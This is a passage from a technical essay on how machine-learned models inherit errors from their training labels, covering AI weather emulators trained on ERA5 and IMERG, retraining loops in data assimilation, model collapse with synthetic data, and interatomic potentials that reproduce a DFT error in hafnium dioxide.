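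Gomez and colleagues conclude that emulators of ERA5 cannot directly produce cyclone intensities that agree with the observed record. They trained small correction models to turn the output of two such emulators, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet v2, into the wind speeds and pressures in IBTrACS, an international archive of storm observations. The corrected forecasts were accurate and reliable up to five days ahead, so in this case a model trained on trusted labels could correct much of the inherited error afterwards. Even linear corrections extracted predictive information that was not in the forecasts' starting conditions, which means the emulators had learned something useful about how storms develop even though their labels had the wrong intensities.

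### Laxmi: new labels for the rain

To find out how much of the rain error comes from the labels, Schmitt and colleagues retrained AIFS-CRPS on rain from IMERG instead of ERA5. Their model, Laxmi, keeps the core atmospheric variables from ERA5. Its training data run from June 2000 to the end of 2023, and the main tests use 50 forecasts from each of 94 start dates in 2024.

Both the loss and the main test score are forms of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which grades a range of forecasts against the single outcome y that occurred:

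CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the second lowers the score of a forecast that includes uncertainty. If 4 mm of rain falls, a forecast that gives equal chances to 2 mm and 6 mm scores 2 − 1 = 1, while a definite forecast of 6 mm scores 2 − 0 = 2.

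A model gets the best average CRPS when its probabilities match the frequencies in its labels. Training on CRPS therefore doesn't reward a forecast of certain drizzle when there is only a chance of a downpour, as training on squared error does. But if the labels contain too much drizzle, a model that minimises CRPS perfectly will forecast too much drizzle. This makes AIFS-CRPS a good baseline for an experiment on labels.

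Laxmi reduced the overprediction of drizzle, meaning rain below 3 mm a day, by 33%. Its other results were also much better than those of AIFS-CRPS and the IFS:

| Scored against IMERG | Laxmi | AIFS-CRPS | IFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of days above 50 mm, relative to IMERG | 68% | about 30% | about 30% |
| Spread-skill ratio at day 1 (ideal: 1) | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Highest spread-skill ratio over 15 days | above 0.97 | at most 0.77 | at most 0.83 |
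| Indian storms with the best forecast of 150 mm, out of 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The first row compares how often heavy rain occurred, so the 68% is not the share of heavy-rain days that Laxmi put in the right place. The storm results do measure location, and in them Laxmi detected more heavy rain without raising more false alarms. At a threshold of 250 mm it tied with the IFS, each giving the best forecast for five storms. Laxmi never produced daily totals above 300 mm, while the IFS produced them about 10% as often as they occur in IMERG.

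The spread-skill ratio, which measures calibration, is the spread of a model's forecasts divided by the typical error of their average. A value below 1 indicates overconfidence. Laxmi's CRPS was 19.3% lower than that of AIFS-CRPS one day ahead and 3.4% lower ten days ahead.

AIFS-CRPS and Laxmi differed in slightly more than their rain data. AIFS-CRPS finished its training on ECMWF's operational analyses, while Laxmi used ERA5 throughout, and their training schedules also differed a little. These differences seem too small to explain a doubling in the frequency of heavy rain. As a further check, Schmitt and colleagues trained a more closely matched pair of models on a coarser grid, one for each rain source.

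### Is Laxmi closer to real rain?

The main weakness of the Laxmi study is that it scores its rain predictions against IMERG, which also supplied its labels, and not against gauges or radar.

Disagreement between datasets also affects how well calibrated a model appears. Suppose a model trained on ERA5 is perfectly calibrated on ERA5, with a spread of 1 mm and a typical error of 1 mm, and that ERA5 and IMERG differ by an amount uncorrelated with the model's error, with a mean square of 3 mm². Scored against IMERG, the model's typical error is √(1 + 3) = 2 mm, and its spread-skill ratio is 0.5. The model looks badly overconfident, but we can't tell from the score alone whether ERA5 or IMERG is at fault. At longer lead times, forecast error grows and the disagreement between the two datasets matters less. That would help to explain why Laxmi's CRPS advantage shrinks so much by day ten, although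 any forecast's advantage tends to fade as the weather becomes less predictable.

Schmitt and colleagues have a reasonable case for choosing IMERG. It is the leading global satellite product in comparisons with radar and gauge networks, and it avoids the errors of ERA5's rain parameterization. They also acknowledge that IMERG has errors from calibration and from converting satellite signals into rain. IMERG and ERA5 differ most in drizzle over the ocean, where it is hardest to check which is right using gauges and ground radar.

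Pfreundschuh and colleagues' label swap, described earlier, offers some independent support. When evaluated against American radar, their model trained on IMERG did better than its twin trained on MERRA-2. But this result does not directly compare IMERG with ERA5.

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google DeepMind model whose separate rain outputs share one network. One output learned from IMERG and another from PARDIG, a new set of rain estimates that the team made with a separate AI model. The team scored both outputs against IMERG, gauge-corrected radar over the United States, and rain gauges.

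WeatherNext 3's IMERG output beat both the previous WeatherNext model, which was trained on rain from analyses, and ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. This held for all three references, at every rain threshold and lead time tested. The result is good evidence that learning from IMERG can improve forecasts of real rain, though WeatherNext 3 is also larger, has finer resolution and takes satellite images as input.

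The two outputs share those advantages, so the comparison between them is cleaner. The IMERG output had the lower error against IMERG, but the PARDIG output did better against the radar and, for six-hour totals, against the gauges. Some of what the IMERG output learned from IMERG must therefore be IMERG's own error. The result is more convincing because IMERG's final version and the radar product both use gauges for calibration, which should if anything favour IMERG. In a shorter test in July and August 2026, the two outputs performed about equally against gauges, but the PARDIG output still did better against radar.

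The size of an improvement also depends on the reference. The PARDIG output had a CRPS lower than that of the two older systems by up to 60% when scored against IMERG, 30% against radar and 10% against gauges. These numbers are not strictly comparable, since the gauge test used 24-hour totals and the others used six-hour totals. The mismatch between gauges and grid cells also adds error to every forecast, which makes any percentage gain smaller. Even so, Laxmi's 19.3% improvement would probably be smaller in a test against gauges.

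Laxmi's two most striking results, on heavy rain and on storms, lack this kind of independent support. Rasp and colleagues stop at 4 mm in six hours, because heavier rain is too rare for reliable scores, and leave extremes to future work.

In some places, switching from ERA5 to IMERG may not help. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) compares both with Indian rain gauges around the start of the monsoon. ERA5 is too dry in the northwest and too wet in the southeast, and IMERG has a similar east–west pattern of error, so a model would learn much the same pattern from either source.

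### Smoothing and a colder past

The smoothing caused by the loss function, described earlier, also adds drizzle. *On the effective resolution of AI weather models* (Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that an ideal model trained to give a single forecast predicts the average of all possible outcomes over the lead times included in its loss.

In the earlier example of 10 mm of rain in one of ten grid cells, a forecast of 10 mm in the wrong cell has a total squared error of 200, with 100 from the cell where the rain fell and 100 from the cell where it was forecast. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast of no rain anywhere has an error of 100, and a forecast of 1 mm in every cell has an error of 90.

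Changing the loss can undo much of the smoothing. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) changes GraphCast's loss to treat errors in a pattern's strength separately from errors in its position. With the new loss, the forecasts contain a realistic amount of detail down to scales of 160 km, compared with 1,250 km before. Forecasts of cyclone strength also improved, so weak cyclones in AI forecasts are due to both the loss and ERA5.

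The older version of AIFS, which used squared loss, shows the effects of both causes. It forecast more than 100 mm of rain in a day only 4% as often as IMERG recorded it, compared with 17% for the IFS. The IFS falls short because of its physics and resolution. The older AIFS falls much further short, which suggests that smoothing removed most of the heavy rain that remained.

Physical constraints can also reduce drizzle. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) reports less drizzle in a version of the FuXi weather model that must balance its global mass and energy budgets. Too much drizzle upsets the balance, and the correction that restores it raises the training loss, so the model learns to produce less drizzle. The paper recommends the method as a remedy for the bias in ERA5's labels, but the constrained version also scored better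 against ERA5 itself. This suggests that the method mostly removed drizzle that smoothing had added beyond the amount in ERA5.

Scoring a model against its own labels can reveal errors that it did not copy from them. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) reports such an error in winter land temperatures. Pangu-Weather was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, and FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Their forecasts for the winters from 2020 to 2025 were colder than ERA5, by 0.26 and 0.35 degrees respectively at two days ahead, and on average resembled the climate of 15–20 years earlier.

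The likely cause is that recent heat is rare in the training data, which is centred on the late 1990s, and the models seem to pull their forecasts towards more common conditions. FourCastNet's nine-day forecasts had a cold bias of 0.91 degrees in the hottest 10% and a minimal one in the coldest 10%. Both models started from American analyses instead of ERA5, which could account for some of the difference. But ACE2, a climate model that Landsberg and Barnes started from ERA5, was also too cold, by 0.35 degrees, in years left out of its training. Correcting ERA5's labels would not remove this bias, but adding more recent years might.

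### Intermittent errors over Ethiopia

While studying GraphCast's mistakes, Christensen and colleagues found an error in ERA5. On about 7% of days between 2014 and 2016, GraphCast's six-hour forecasts for 06:00 UTC were up to 5 degrees colder than ERA5 over the Ethiopian Highlands. On those days ERA5's temperature jumped abruptly, while GraphCast's did not. ERA5's temperatures higher in the atmosphere did not jump either, and ECMWF's own background forecasts agreed with GraphCast.

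The cause was the timing of reports. A group of Ethiopian stations often skips the 06:00 UTC report, at nine in the morning local time, and sends one at noon instead. When a report is missing, ERA5 accepts another from within three hours, choosing a later report over an earlier one. It therefore compares a noon temperature with a forecast for nine in the morning. The difference is usually more than 7.5 degrees, so ERA5 rejects the report, but sometimes it is slightly less and ERA5 accepts it. By the earlier formula, three neighbouring stations that each read 7 degrees too high would raise the analysis by 4.4 degrees.

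GraphCast was trained on these years but did not reproduce the jumps. On days without jumps, its forecasts for the region were 0.14 degrees too warm. A bias this warm is unusual for a region of this size, at the 98.8th percentile of land areas worldwide, although biases of this magnitude in either direction are common.

Theory also predicts a small warm bias. GraphCast is trained with squared loss, so when it cannot predict which days will have an error, it minimizes the loss by including the average error in its output. An error of 3 degrees on 7% of days averages 0.2 degrees across all days. The errors were rarer in some earlier years, such as 2000, when they occurred on 0.5% of days, so the average over GraphCast's training period was probably lower. A bias of 0.14 degrees is therefore about the expected size, though the match could be a coincidence.

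Occasional errors are therefore diluted but not fully removed. A model copies the errors it can predict. Drizzle in ERA5 depends on the state of the atmosphere, which is part of the model's input, so the model can learn when ERA5 will produce it. The input doesn't include the timing of station reports, but the Ethiopian errors are somewhat more common on days with a smaller daily temperature range, so a model that learned this pattern could start to reproduce them.

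The same difference explains how Christensen and colleagues could find the error. GraphCast had failed to learn the jumps, so its forecasts differed from its labels. Comparing forecasts with labels would not expose the drizzle bias, because a successful emulator reproduces ERA5's drizzle. ERA5's own uncertainty estimates were only slightly larger when its errors were largest. At Addis Ababa, their spread was 0.51 degrees for the tenth of days with the largest errors, compared with about 0.45 on other days.

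Errors in the starting conditions also had little effect on forecasts. When GraphCast started from a state about 3 degrees too warm, its six-hour forecast became only about 0.1 degrees colder.

Small errors in ERA5 may still limit what a model can learn. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig gave six AI models starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a physics model, such differences grow quickly around storms and limit useful forecasts to about 12–13 days. None of the AI models reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way. Some models' results implied that better starting data could extend forecasts indefinitely, while in others the differences grew quickly only because of numerical noise.

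Selz and Craig attribute the failure mainly to the analyses used in training, whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the differences they tested. These errors hide tiny differences in the training data, so a model cannot easily learn how such differences grow. The explanation is plausible because the models varied widely in architecture and size, but Selz and Craig did not retrain any of them on other data. They also found no sign that the failure harms everyday forecasts, where the starting uncertainty is much larger.

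### Learning from observations: WeatherNext 3

Training on observations could keep models from inheriting the errors in analyses. WeatherNext 3 is trained partly this way, with targets that include, besides analyses, satellite images, temperature and humidity reports from weather stations, and cyclone positions and strengths from IBTrACS.

The station output made the largest difference. Rasp and colleagues kept 5% of the land stations out of training and tested on the airport stations among them. At short lead times, CRPS for temperature was up to 30% lower than for the previous WeatherNext model and up to 40% lower than for ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Better labels account for only part of this improvement, because the station output also receives the exact elevation of each site and gives forecasts on a finer grid, although the older forecasts were also corrected for elevation.

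Gains for cyclones were small but consistent. However, the comparison is of little use for judging the value of observed records, because the previous model had already trained on them.

WeatherNext 3 still depends heavily on analyses. Each forecast starts from one, and most of the network's training targets come from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational system. The team froze the rest of the network when they trained the station output, so the station reports could change only how the model converts its internal representation of the weather into local temperatures.

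Analyses also affect the station labels. Before training, Rasp and colleagues discarded temperature reports that differed from ERA5 by more than 5 degrees. This removes reports from faulty instruments, but where ERA5 itself is wrong by more than 5 degrees, it also removes correct reports from which the model could have learned to fix the error. They did not apply this filter to the test data, so the scores still reflect those cases.

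Stations are also scarce in many parts of the world. When trained on real stations alone, the model had strong biases in places such as the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans. The team added 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, with values taken from ERA5 or the operational system. This sharply reduced the biases without lowering accuracy at the held-out stations. But the model is again learning from analyses in the regions with the fewest observations, where analyses rely most on the physics model. Most of the real stations outside airports are in Europe and North America, so the held-out stations are of little use for measuring the errors that remain elsewhere.

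The rain labels for WeatherNext 3 come from another AI model, PARDIG. A radar on the core satellite of the Global Precipitation Measurement mission observes rain directly, but only along a narrow track. The team trained PARDIG to use other satellite data and ERA5 or operational analyses to predict rain estimates based on this radar and a microwave sensor. They then used PARDIG to produce hourly rain estimates for the whole globe from 1999 onwards, and trained WeatherNext 3 on them. Any systematic error PARDIG makes between the satellite's passes can therefore reach the forecasts.

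Rasp and colleagues say that in preliminary tests PARDIG matched ground radar and gauges substantially better than IMERG did, but they have not yet published the details. The radar in their forecast tests covers only the contiguous United States, and gauges are sparse in much of the tropics and absent from most of the ocean. An error that PARDIG makes only in those parts of the tropics and ocean could pass through both models without affecting the results of either set of tests.

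## Retraining on data the model helped to produce

In the cases so far, training a model did not change the source of its labels. ERA5 stays the same however many emulators are trained on it. But a forecasting centre might use a new model to make better analyses and then train a successor on them, or a developer might train a language model on text that an earlier version wrote. Each round of training can then correct the previous round's errors, repeat them or add to them.

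### How the assimilation cycle carries a model's error

Data assimilation already contains a loop of this kind, because each short forecast starts from the previous analysis. Any error that remains in that analysis after the observations are included enters the forecast, and the model adds more.

Suppose the model warms each six-hour forecast by 0.1 degrees too much, and observations remove 36% of the forecast's error, as in the earlier ERA5 example. The first forecast is 0.1 degrees too warm, and the first analysis is 0.064 degrees too warm. If that error persists, the second forecast is 0.164 degrees too warm. The error stops growing when forecasts are 0.28 degrees too warm, because the observations then remove as much in each cycle as the model adds. The analyses are then 0.18 degrees too warm, nearly twice what the model adds in one forecast.

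Bach (2026), in *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, derives the general result. For a single variable, let b be the error that the model adds per forecast, m the share of an existing error that survives to the next forecast, and K the share that observations remove. The forecast's systematic error settles at

b / (1 − m(1 − K))

and the analysis keeps a share 1 − K of it. With no observations K is zero, so if m is 0.9, the error builds up to ten times b. A successor trained on these analyses learns from labels that contain the accumulated error.

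### An experiment with a known truth

Nobody knows the exact state of the real atmosphere, so it is hard to measure how much of this error a successor inherits. In *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model*, Elliott, Arcomano and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by treating ERA5 as the true atmosphere, so that ERA5's own errors did not matter. They made artificial observations by adding random noise to six-hourly ERA5 values at 500 fixed locations, about 11% of the model's horizontal grid points.

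Their physics model, SPEEDY, is a simple one with grid points about 300 km apart. They also built hybrids, which combine SPEEDY's forecast with the output of a machine-learning component. Three hybrids shared the same design but learned from different data covering 1981–2009:

- The truth-trained hybrid learned from ERA5 itself.
- The first-round hybrid learned from analyses made with SPEEDY and the artificial observations.
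- The retrained hybrid learned from analyses made with the first-round hybrid and the same kind of observations.

The team then used each hybrid as the forecast model in a new assimilation run for 2011 and compared the resulting analyses with ERA5. The table gives the change in error relative to analyses made with SPEEDY alone.

| Analysis error | Truth-trained | First-round | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
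| Upper-level temperature | −35.3% | −17.9% | −19.9% |
| Mid-level humidity | −15% | −4.2% | −7.3% |
| Near-surface temperature | −46.3% | +2.4% | +13.5% |
| Near-surface humidity | −48.5% | −0.1% | +8.3% |
| Surface pressure | −93% | +0.1% | +0.5% |

A hybrid can learn to improve on SPEEDY from SPEEDY's own analyses because those analyses also contain information from observations. For upper-level temperature, the first-round hybrid, trained on these analyses, achieved about half the improvement of a hybrid trained on the truth, and retraining added a little more. For near-surface temperature, the truth-trained hybrid did even better, but the first-round hybrid made the analyses slightly worse, and retraining made them worse still.

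The surface pressure error comes from SPEEDY's terrain. Surface pressure depends on the height of the ground, and SPEEDY's coarse grid flattens mountains and fills in valleys, so it calculates pressures for the wrong heights. Elliott and colleagues left this mismatch in place because real forecasting has it too. The typical error was about 17.5 hectopascals (hPa) with SPEEDY, the first-round hybrid and the retrained hybrid, roughly what a height error of 150 metres would cause. With the truth-trained hybrid, it was only 1.3 hPa.

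The artificial pressure observations had a typical error of only 1 hPa, but they corrected little of the forecasts' pressure error. The assimilation scheme weights a forecast according to the spread among 40 slightly different forecasts. All 40 use the same terrain, so they share the error and their spread does not reveal it. If the 40 forecasts differed by, say, 0.2 hPa, the earlier formula would give K = 0.04, and an observation would remove only 0.7 hPa of the 17.5 hPa error. Most grid points have no observation, and a reading from a neighbouring point helps little when the height error changes from one point to the next. The analyses therefore keep almost the whole error. SPEEDY's forecasts and the labels contain nearly the same wrong pressure, so training does not push the hybrid to correct it.

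Elliott and colleagues suggest two remedies that they have not tested in this system. One is to estimate and remove the pressure bias during assimilation, which worked well for SPEEDY in earlier research. The other is to give the hybrid ERA5's terrain as an extra input. I expect this second remedy to help less, because the hybrid would still be learning from labels with the wrong pressures.

Retraining mostly helped where the first round had already helped, because the first-round hybrid's analyses became the new labels. Elliott and colleagues report that retraining improved four of 13 combinations of variable and height and worsened nine, mostly by small amounts. The four that improved included all three whose error the first round had cut by more than 10%.

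Near the surface, the largest losses were around the poles and over ice, where even the truth-trained hybrid performed poorly. Some of these errors therefore began in the student model, and retraining turned them into errors in the labels. Elliott and colleagues found that retraining did not reduce the systematic errors in other variables either. They caution that retraining might be more effective with a better assimilation scheme.

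Forecasts improved more than analyses. All three hybrids soon outperformed SPEEDY, and near-surface wind forecasts from the truth-trained hybrid were as accurate after 96 hours as SPEEDY's after 70. Surprisingly, after one to three days the first-round and retrained hybrids had lower errors than the truth-trained hybrid for most variables.

Part of that advantage came from forecasts that varied less from place to place, which reduces the double penalty described earlier. At long lead times, when a forecast is no longer related to the actual weather, its mean squared error levels off at roughly the variance of the forecast plus that of the weather, so a lower ceiling means a less variable forecast. For mid-level north–south wind, the estimated ceiling was 10.52 metres per second for the truth-trained hybrid, 9.57 for the first-round hybrid and 9.79 for the retrained one. This loss of variability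 matters for ensembles, which need to cover the full range of possible weather. The advantage probably also arose because analyses made with SPEEDY or a hybrid contain states that the hybrid can maintain more easily than those in ERA5.

### When another round removes the error

A simplified calculation shows when retraining can remove a systematic error. Suppose a temperature anomaly x shrinks to mx by the next forecast, and every analysis is too warm by β. The successor learns to turn x + β into mx + β. This is the correct model with an error of (1 − m)β added at each step, since m(x + β) + (1 − m)β = mx + β. Using that error as b in the earlier formula gives the systematic error in the next set of analyses:

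new error = β × (1 − K)(1 − m) / (1 − m(1 − K))

With m = 0.9, the share of the original error that remains is:

| Share of forecast error that observations remove (K) | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 15% | 0.3% | almost 0% |
| 4% | 71% | 35% | 3% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without observations, the fraction in the formula is exactly 1, so retraining preserves the error indefinitely. Any new systematic error the student introduces adds to it. Elliott and colleagues' experiment included observations of surface pressure, but the assimilation scheme used them so little that surface pressure was close to the case without observations.

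Bach proves a matching result for many variables at once, using a related procedure. The procedure averages the corrections that observations make to the forecasts, adds this average to every new forecast and repeats the assimilation. If the dynamics are linear, the model's error is constant and the observations are unbiased, repeated rounds remove all the bias that affects the observations. Any remaining bias is equivalent to a constant shift in the state that leaves every observation unchanged, so no method that uses only the observations can detect it. Errors in unmeasured variables can still be corrected when they spread to variables that instruments measure, as they usually do.

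In Bach's test with four variables and two observations, the first round cut the observable bias to about 16% of its previous size. The total bias levelled off at 0.39, close to the predicted 0.38. However, biased observations pull the model towards their error, and if the model's error depends on the weather, repeatedly applying a constant correction can make the results worse. A neural network that learned a state-dependent correction did better in a small nonlinear test, where three rounds cut the bias in the observed variables to about a fifth.

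Elliott and colleagues based their procedure on an experiment in *Using Data Assimilation to Train a Hybrid Forecast System* (Wikner, Pathak and colleagues, 2021). The experiment used a simple chaotic system, measured at 16 of 64 points, and a physics model with one coefficient 20% too large. Using the first two generations of hybrids for assimilation substantially reduced the analysis error, including at unmeasured points, but later generations helped less. Measurements at any point could help to reveal the wrong coefficient because it was the same everywhere, whereas terrain errors differ from place to place. Even in this favourable case, the useful length of forecasts grew by only about 10% after one extra round and then stopped improving.

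Retraining was more successful for sea ice, which satellites observe over wide areas. In *Machine learning for online sea ice bias correction within global ice-ocean simulations*, Gregory, Bushuk and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the corrections that satellite data made to an ocean and ice model. They then ran a simulation of 1982–2017 in which the network corrected the ice every five days and satellite data corrected the remaining error. They retrained the network to predict the sum of both corrections, and repeated this for three rounds.

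In tests on 2018–2022, the uncorrected model's typical error in ice concentration (the share of the sea surface covered by ice) was 17.8% in the Arctic and 20.0% in the Antarctic. The original network reduced these errors by 1.9 and 3.9 percentage points, and the retrained one by 3.9 and 5.9. The retrained network did about as well as assimilating satellite data throughout the test. Fresh satellite corrections in each round made this possible. However, the test data came from the same satellite method as the corrections, so the scores could not reveal errors in that method.

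Weather centres usually stop after one round. Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026), in *Batched NN 4D-Var*, explain that the small gains rarely justify recomputing a full reanalysis. Their alternative, which they tested in ECMWF's physics-based model, starts from existing analyses but trains a correction network to match observations over the following 48 hours. When they trained on these periods in date order, some errors fell by more than 10% during the training year, but forecasts for the next year got worse. Shuffling the periods and averaging the updates from eight at a time improved forecasts for the unseen year overall, although some got worse in the tropics. The winds kept the same kinetic energy, so smoothing does not explain the improvement.

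Adrian, Sanz-Alonso and Willett (2026), in *Auto-differentiable data assimilation*, learn the forecast model and the assimilation settings together from incomplete observations. Such methods do not use the analysis as the training target, but they still cannot correct an error that does not affect the observations.

### Model collapse

Generative models can go through a similar loop with no observations to correct them. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that can follow when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024).

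Sampling alone can cause rare material to disappear. Suppose a phrase appears in 0.1% of the original examples, and each model learns from 1,000 examples generated by the previous one. As long as the phrase keeps its original frequency, each sample has a 37% chance of not containing it. If a sample doesn't contain it, a model that only copied the frequencies in that sample would never produce the phrase, and neither would its successors. Real language models give unseen phrases some probability, so the loss is more gradual, but rare material is still the most vulnerable.

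Repeated training also turns random error into systematic error. Each sample differs from the original data by chance, but once a model has learned those differences, they recur throughout its output, and generating more examples won't average them away.

To see how the error grows, suppose a "model" is just the average of a batch of numbers, and each new batch scatters around the previous model. Let εᵢ be the random error of the average of batch i, with variance s², and let wᵢ be the model after round i. If each batch replaces the last, then

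wᵢ = wᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ

and the variance grows by s² every round. If developers keep all the earlier batches, including the original real one, the new batch is only 1/i of the data. The old batches already average to wᵢ₋₁, so

wᵢ = wᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ/i

The variance is then s²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds about 1.64s². Using ever larger batches of purely synthetic data falls between these two cases:

| Error variance, in units of s² | Replace the data | Replace with growing batches | Keep all the data |
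|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| Round 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) prove that linear regression follows the same pattern. They also trained small language models on children's stories. Replacing the stories each round increased the test error, while keeping them and adding new ones left it the same or lower. Models that generate molecular shapes behaved similarly. For models that generate faces, keeping the data slowed the deterioration but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

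Keeping the data does not protect against systematic error in the same way. If fitting a model adds the same error c every round, the second formula becomes wᵢ = wᵢ₋₁ + (c + εᵢ)/i. The systematic part is c(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). It reaches 2.9c after ten rounds and 5.2c after a hundred, and it has no upper limit. This may partly explain why the face models kept getting worse, though Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave the cause open.

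Other theoretical results depend on what the model can learn. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without some of those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast even if the original data remain in the training set.

Researchers also mean different things by "collapse". *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. That result does not necessarily contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who ask whether error grows without limit over many rounds. If a fixed share q of the labels has a systematic error e, a flexible student trained with squared loss learns an error of qe. Adding more data in the same proportions won't reduce that error, so progress can stall even if the error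 never grows.

### Filtering the output

Developers often filter generated data before training on it. In an arithmetic experiment, *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) found that a model trained on 10 million unfiltered examples did worse than the model that generated them, which had learned from only 200,000. Selecting examples with a perfect verifier, a system that accepts or rejects outputs, nearly doubled the accuracy.

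Real verifiers make mistakes. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove for linear regression that repeated filtering and retraining draws a model towards the verifier's own estimate. A simplified version has the model move a share w of the way there each round. If eₖ is the model's error after k rounds and c is the verifier's systematic error, then

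eₖ₊₁ = (1 − w)eₖ + wc

eₖ = c + (1 − w)ᵏ(e₀ − c)

The verifier's error replaces the original error if 0 < w ≤ 1. If w = 0, the original error remains, as it does in assimilation without observations.

Suppose the first model has only random error, with a mean square of 1, and w is 0.5. Ignoring new sampling error, its mean squared error changes as follows:

| Verifier's error | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
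|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.33 | 1.74 | 2.25 |

Even the poor verifier helps in the first round, because it reduces the model's random error more than it increases the systematic error, but later rounds reverse this gain.

Yi and colleagues tested filtering on a model that generates handwritten digits, starting with only 500 real images. For each digit, they kept the 10% of generated images that a verifier rated most realistic. After 40 rounds of retraining, the model scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 images, so filtering passed on information from real data. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the model improved less and sometimes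 got worse. Even the verifier trained on all 60,000 tended to reject unusual digits that were harder for the model to generate, which limited variety.

In their summarization test, 15 rounds of filtering brought early gains that then levelled off, while retraining without filtering brought no clear improvement. The filter compared each summary with a human-written reference, which most developers generating new data would not have. If their verifier were imperfect, they would need some trusted labels to decide when to stop, because the verifier's own scores can keep rising after accuracy has started to fall.

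## Models trained on physics simulators

In a weather analysis, observations remove some of the physics model's error before anyone trains on the result. In chemistry and fluid dynamics, the labels usually come from a simulator alone. A simulator can be wrong because its equations describe nature incorrectly or because it solves the right equations inaccurately. Models trained on simulator output have sometimes avoided errors in the solution, but there is little evidence that they avoid errors in the equations.

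### Density functional theory and interatomic potentials

Many properties of a material follow from how its energy changes as its atoms move. Quantum mechanics determines this energy, but solving its equations exactly for many interacting electrons is far too expensive. Density functional theory (DFT) makes the problem manageable by working with the electron density n, the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point. For fixed nuclei, it looks for the density that minimises

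E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + H[n] + Exc[n]

Here T is the kinetic energy of imaginary non-interacting electrons with the same density, V is the attraction between electrons and nuclei, and H is the repulsion between electrons, treating their density as a smooth cloud of charge. The exchange-correlation energy, Exc, covers everything else, such as the tendency of electrons to stay apart. An exact Exc exists in theory, but nobody has a usable formula for it, so chemists approximate it.

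Each approximation is called a functional. The simplest, the local density approximation (LDA), treats each point as if it lay in a uniform gas of electrons. PBE, named after Perdew, Burke and Ernzerhof, also accounts for how quickly the density changes from place to place. PBEsol is a version of PBE adjusted for solids, and SCAN uses even more information. According to *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026), PBE is accurate enough for many properties of bulk materials but not for defects and vibrations. More accurate functionals exist, but they require much more computation.

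Even PBE is slow for large systems. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a much faster model that learns from DFT results. Most potentials add up a learned energy v for each atom, which depends on the atom's surroundings:

E = Σ v(surroundings of atom i)

The force on an atom is the negative gradient of the energy E with respect to the atom's position. Training adjusts v until the energies, forces and stresses match the DFT values for thousands or millions of structures. A functional's error is systematic, so a potential that fits the DFT labels perfectly has the same error.

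### The wrong ground state of hafnium dioxide

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *A wrong ground-state structure of HfO2 predicted by machine-learning interatomic potentials*, trained a potential on 8,500 PBE calculations of hafnium dioxide and used it to search for the ground state, the crystal structure with the lowest energy. Experiments show that the ground state is monoclinic, with the symmetry label P2₁/c. The search instead found a structure labelled I4₁/amd, with an energy 17 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) lower per HfO₂ unit.

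That is 5.7 meV per atom, about four times the potential's average fitting error of 1.43 meV. Direct PBE calculations also put the wrong structure 17 meV below the right one, so the potential had copied its labels correctly.

Searches with three public potentials, NequIP-OAM-L, MatterSim and MACE-MP-0, gave the same wrong answer. All three were trained on PBE calculations, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

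Comparing functionals reveals the problem. Tang and colleagues tried PBE, PBE with a correction for weak long-range attraction, SCAN, PBEsol and LDA. Only plain PBE makes I4₁/amd the most stable structure. Its relative energy rises steadily through the list, and LDA makes it the least stable structure considered. Another structure, Pbcn, lies 50 meV above the true ground state with PBE and 180 meV above it with LDA. Both structures have unusually large volumes, and PBE favours larger volumes than the other functionals do, which probably explains the error. LDA gets this ranking right, but that does not make it better in general.

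PBE is one of the most widely used functionals, yet the team knew of no earlier report of this low-energy structure. Searching for the lowest-energy structure is a good way to expose such errors, because the search favours any structure whose energy the potential underestimates.

How much the error matters depends on what is being calculated. Hafnium dioxide also has a ferroelectric form, with an electric polarization that a voltage can reverse. Tang and colleagues calculated four paths for this reversal. When they held the crystal's dimensions fixed, PBE and PBEsol gave similar energy barriers. When they let the crystal expand or contract, the results diverged, and on one path PBE produced a Pbcn-like intermediate that did not appear with PBEsol.

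### Softening

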